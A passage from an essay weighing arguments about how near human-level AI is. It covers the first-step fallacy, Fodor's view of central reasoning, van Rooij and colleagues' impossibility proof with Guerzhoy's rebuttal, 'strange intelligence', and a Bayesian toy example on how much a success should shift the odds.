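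Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, agrees with Cannell that the cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm, but rejects Cannell's conclusion about current networks. *Foom & Doom*, his pair of essays from June 2025, argues that nobody has discovered this algorithm yet. Language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have written, whereas humanity invented language, science and technology with nobody to imitate. If Byrnes is right, the successes of today's networks are weak evidence of how near human-level AI is. Researchers could find the missing algorithm soon or much later, and he expects very rapid progress once they do.

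Some of his critics point out that several rival designs now perform about as well as transformers. They take this to mean that data and scale matter more than the exact algorithm, though it could also mean that all these designs share a limitation. The point about imitation has weakened somewhat, because companies now use reinforcement learning, which can reward a method that nobody has written down.

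### The first monkey to climb a tree

Sceptics often accuse optimists of the first-step fallacy, a term the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus defined it, in a passage Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, as the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in real intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

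Overly optimistic predictions have often followed real achievements in AI. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's networks, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. According to Dreyfus and Mitchell, the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. Mitchell adds that people misjudge which tasks are difficult. Seeing and walking feel easy because evolution has had so long to perfect them, so a machine that wins at chess may still be far from doing what a small child can.

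The monkey analogy is a good argument against assuming that progress will continue, but it doesn't show that progress will stop. A monkey climbing a tree has to stop at the top, and the two sides disagree about whether the methods behind today's AI have a similar limit.

AI has since overcome some of the obstacles that sceptics cited. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no computer could reliably translate "The box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a toy box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. Ordinary chatbots now translate it correctly. Mitchell's first example was driverless cars, which several companies had promised for 2020 but failed to deliver. By 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, though only in a few cities. Both obstacles were real, and Bar-Hillel's took about sixty years to overcome. But they did not require the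 completely different approach that the comparison with the moon suggests, at least once researchers had large networks and enough data.

### Twenty questions with nature

Allen Newell had a similar worry about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind does things one at a time or all at once. He admired the individual studies but doubted that answering such questions one by one would produce a theory of the mind. The same doubt can apply to research on neural networks. One network predicts activity in IT, another follows a voice in a crowd and a third finds its way through a maze, but nobody has combined them into a system that does all three.

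One of Newell's remedies was to build a single program for many tasks, such as one that could take a whole intelligence test. Language models can now do this, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the models can score above the human average. Engineers didn't build language models by joining separate models of separate mental functions, so the fact that those separate models don't combine into a general intelligence is a poor reason to think that human-level AI is far away.

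The worry remains for psychology. Newell wanted a program that did the tasks the way people do them, and a language model can pass an intelligence test without showing how people pass it. Even Centaur, which predicts behaviour in many kinds of experiment, doesn't explain how the abilities behind that behaviour fit together. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends making experiments and models more naturalistic, partly because people's behaviour and brain activity can differ between natural situations and simple laboratory tasks. The findings might generalise better, but researchers would still have to turn them into a theory.

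### Reasoning that draws on everything one knows

Jerry Fodor thought that the parts of the mind scientists could model were the easier ones. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that a module such as vision uses only a limited range of information. For example, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Central systems, which decide what to believe and do, can draw on anything a person knows. If a neighbour's car is still outside at noon on a Monday, she may be ill or on holiday, or the car may have broken down, and the best clue could be something she said about her job last month. How believable an explanation is also depends on the person's beliefs as a whole, including how many of them the person would have to give up to accept it.

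Fodor saw no practical way for a computer to do this, since it can't check all its stored information before each decision. He concluded that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anyone understands it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes the same flexibility. A person can play chess, work out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later use the episode in a novel.

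If Fodor is right, we can infer little about the rest of the mind from the many successes with vision and hearing. Language models are the best evidence against his pessimism. Nobody gave them rules for deciding what is relevant, but the best ones can now complete many real freelance projects, which they could hardly do without combining many kinds of knowledge.

Models are weaker at revising their beliefs as a whole. Someone who discovers that a friend has lied may reconsider years of shared history, whereas a model's weights stay the same when a user corrects it. Fodor may also have been right about understanding, because engineers have built systems that often find the relevant fact, but nobody can yet explain in any detail how they do it.

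### A proof that it can't be done?

van Rooij and colleagues make the strongest claim on the pessimistic side. They say they have proved that no one can build a human-like system by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. The proof imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations. She has to find a program A, of limited length, that does only slightly better than chance:

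P(A(s) is human-like) ≥ (number of human-like behaviours / number of possible behaviours) + ε

Here s is a situation and ε is a small margin. If 4 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, chance is 4 percent, and 5 percent might be enough. The method doesn't even have to succeed every time. The proof then proceeds as follows:

1. Consider a puzzle that has nothing to do with people. You receive examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which.
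2. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable. On standard assumptions, the time it takes grows so fast with the length of the questions that no computer could keep up.
3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. You could give it the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist.
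4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible. So Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

The researchers conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only appears human-like. They also apply the argument to partial successes. If engineers could feasibly model each part of the mind and feasibly combine the parts, they could feasibly build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

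*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the third step. That step assumes that Dr. Ingenia's method works on the puzzle's examples, but it only needs to work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. A method could exploit that structure and still be useless on the puzzle. Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would also "prove" that no network can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, or even to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint, although networks can do both.

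The objection succeeds because the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable patterns. Children are a further reason to doubt that it is, since they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, with the help of whatever evolution built in. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved that a fast method can learn human behaviour, so it might still be too hard to learn.

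Existing models don't refute the theorem either. Centaur predicts the choices of new people much better than chance, but the theorem is about how quickly the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. Success at one level of complexity doesn't show how quickly it grows. Radboud University reports that van Rooij and Guest still warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human thinking. That advice doesn't depend on the proof, since a system can be very capable and still be a poor model of people.

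### Strange intelligence

Cannell expected human-level AI to resemble the brain, and van Rooij and colleagues treat a lack of resemblance as a sign of failure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel separate intelligence from resemblance to humans. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. They call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours in what it does or in how it does it. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others.

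Networks can become more capable while becoming less like people. Some vision networks are more accurate than people but match the inferior temporal (IT) cortex less well than less accurate networks do, and reasoning models have lost some human biases as they have improved. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an AI could be radically non-human and still be comparable with people on separate dimensions, such as planning or learning.

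If AI is strange, a single result is weak evidence about its general ability. A high score on an intelligence test doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people, and a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that it is unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare adversarial images to optical illusions, which fool people but don't lead anyone to conclude that people lack general intelligence.

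They go further and reject the idea of a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They argue that there are too many kinds of goal and environment, and that any way of weighting them would be arbitrary. If so, the distance to human-level AI has no single value. But a system that does at least as well as an ordinary adult in every faculty is human-level whatever the weights. The choice of weights matters only while a system falls short in some faculty, as GPT-5 did in memory.

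Models' abilities also vary together more than the theory might suggest. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in public language models' scores on a set of standard tests. But these tests mostly involved text, and a model can rank high among other models while having strengths and weaknesses very different from a person's.

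### How much a success should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a success as evidence. Let "near" mean that human-level AI arrives within ten years, and "far" that it takes longer. Then:

new odds of near = old odds × P(success | near) / P(success | far)

Here is a toy example with invented numbers, for someone who starts with a 20 percent probability of "near":

| | Success A | Success B |
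|---|---|---|
| Probability of the success if near | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the success if far | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The success multiplies the odds by | 1.125 | 6 |
| Probability of near after the success | 22% | 60% |
| Probability of near if it fails to happen | 11% | 10% |

Success A barely changes the odds that human-level AI is near, because it was likely either way. Success B is less likely than A even if human-level AI is near, but it is much less likely still if human-level AI is far away, so it raises the odds more. The bottom row shows that failing at a task where everyone expected success can change the odds more than a success does. But if AI is a strange intelligence, odd failures at easy tasks are likely even when human-level AI is near, so they should lower the odds less than they seem to.

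Fifteen successes like A would together multiply the odds by almost six if they were independent, but the successes in this field aren't. Once deep networks had learned to recognise objects, even a pessimist would have expected them to learn to recognise words and musical genres, so each further success of that kind raises the odds less.

Most of the results about separate mental functions resemble success A. Fodor thought that perceptual modules were the part of the mind that science could explain, so he had no reason to be surprised by networks that see and hear. High brain scores are weak evidence too, since a human-level system doesn't need to resemble a brain. Centaur's predictions of people's choices show that a network can learn regularities in human behaviour from ten million examples. Someone who thought human-level AI was far away could easily have expected that.

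Successes that sceptics had ruled out in advance should change the odds most. One example is interpreting Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. Another involves Dettmers, who wrote that he could look at an unfamiliar plant and judge how much water it needed and how it would feel to touch, and that deep learning couldn't do this and wouldn't for quite some time. General-purpose models now answer such questions from a photograph. The rapid rise in completed freelance projects is probably another example, because the projects require many abilities at once and someone persuaded by the first-step fallacy argument would have expected progress to stall there.

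Nobody knows whether the ratio for any of these is close to six. People can easily decide afterwards that a success was predictable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a remark often credited to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence": "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Optimists can make the opposite mistake by forgetting their failed predictions of success. A well-known test also becomes weaker evidence once companies train their models for it, because a high score is then likely whether human-level AI is near or far.

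Lasting memory would be a better test. Suppose a system started an ordinary office job, learned from its mistakes without losing earlier skills, and after six months knew its colleagues and their work as well as a person hired on the same day. Pessimists have good reasons to doubt that today's methods can produce this, so success would make it considerably more likely that human-level AI is near, provided that nobody had built the system for that one job.
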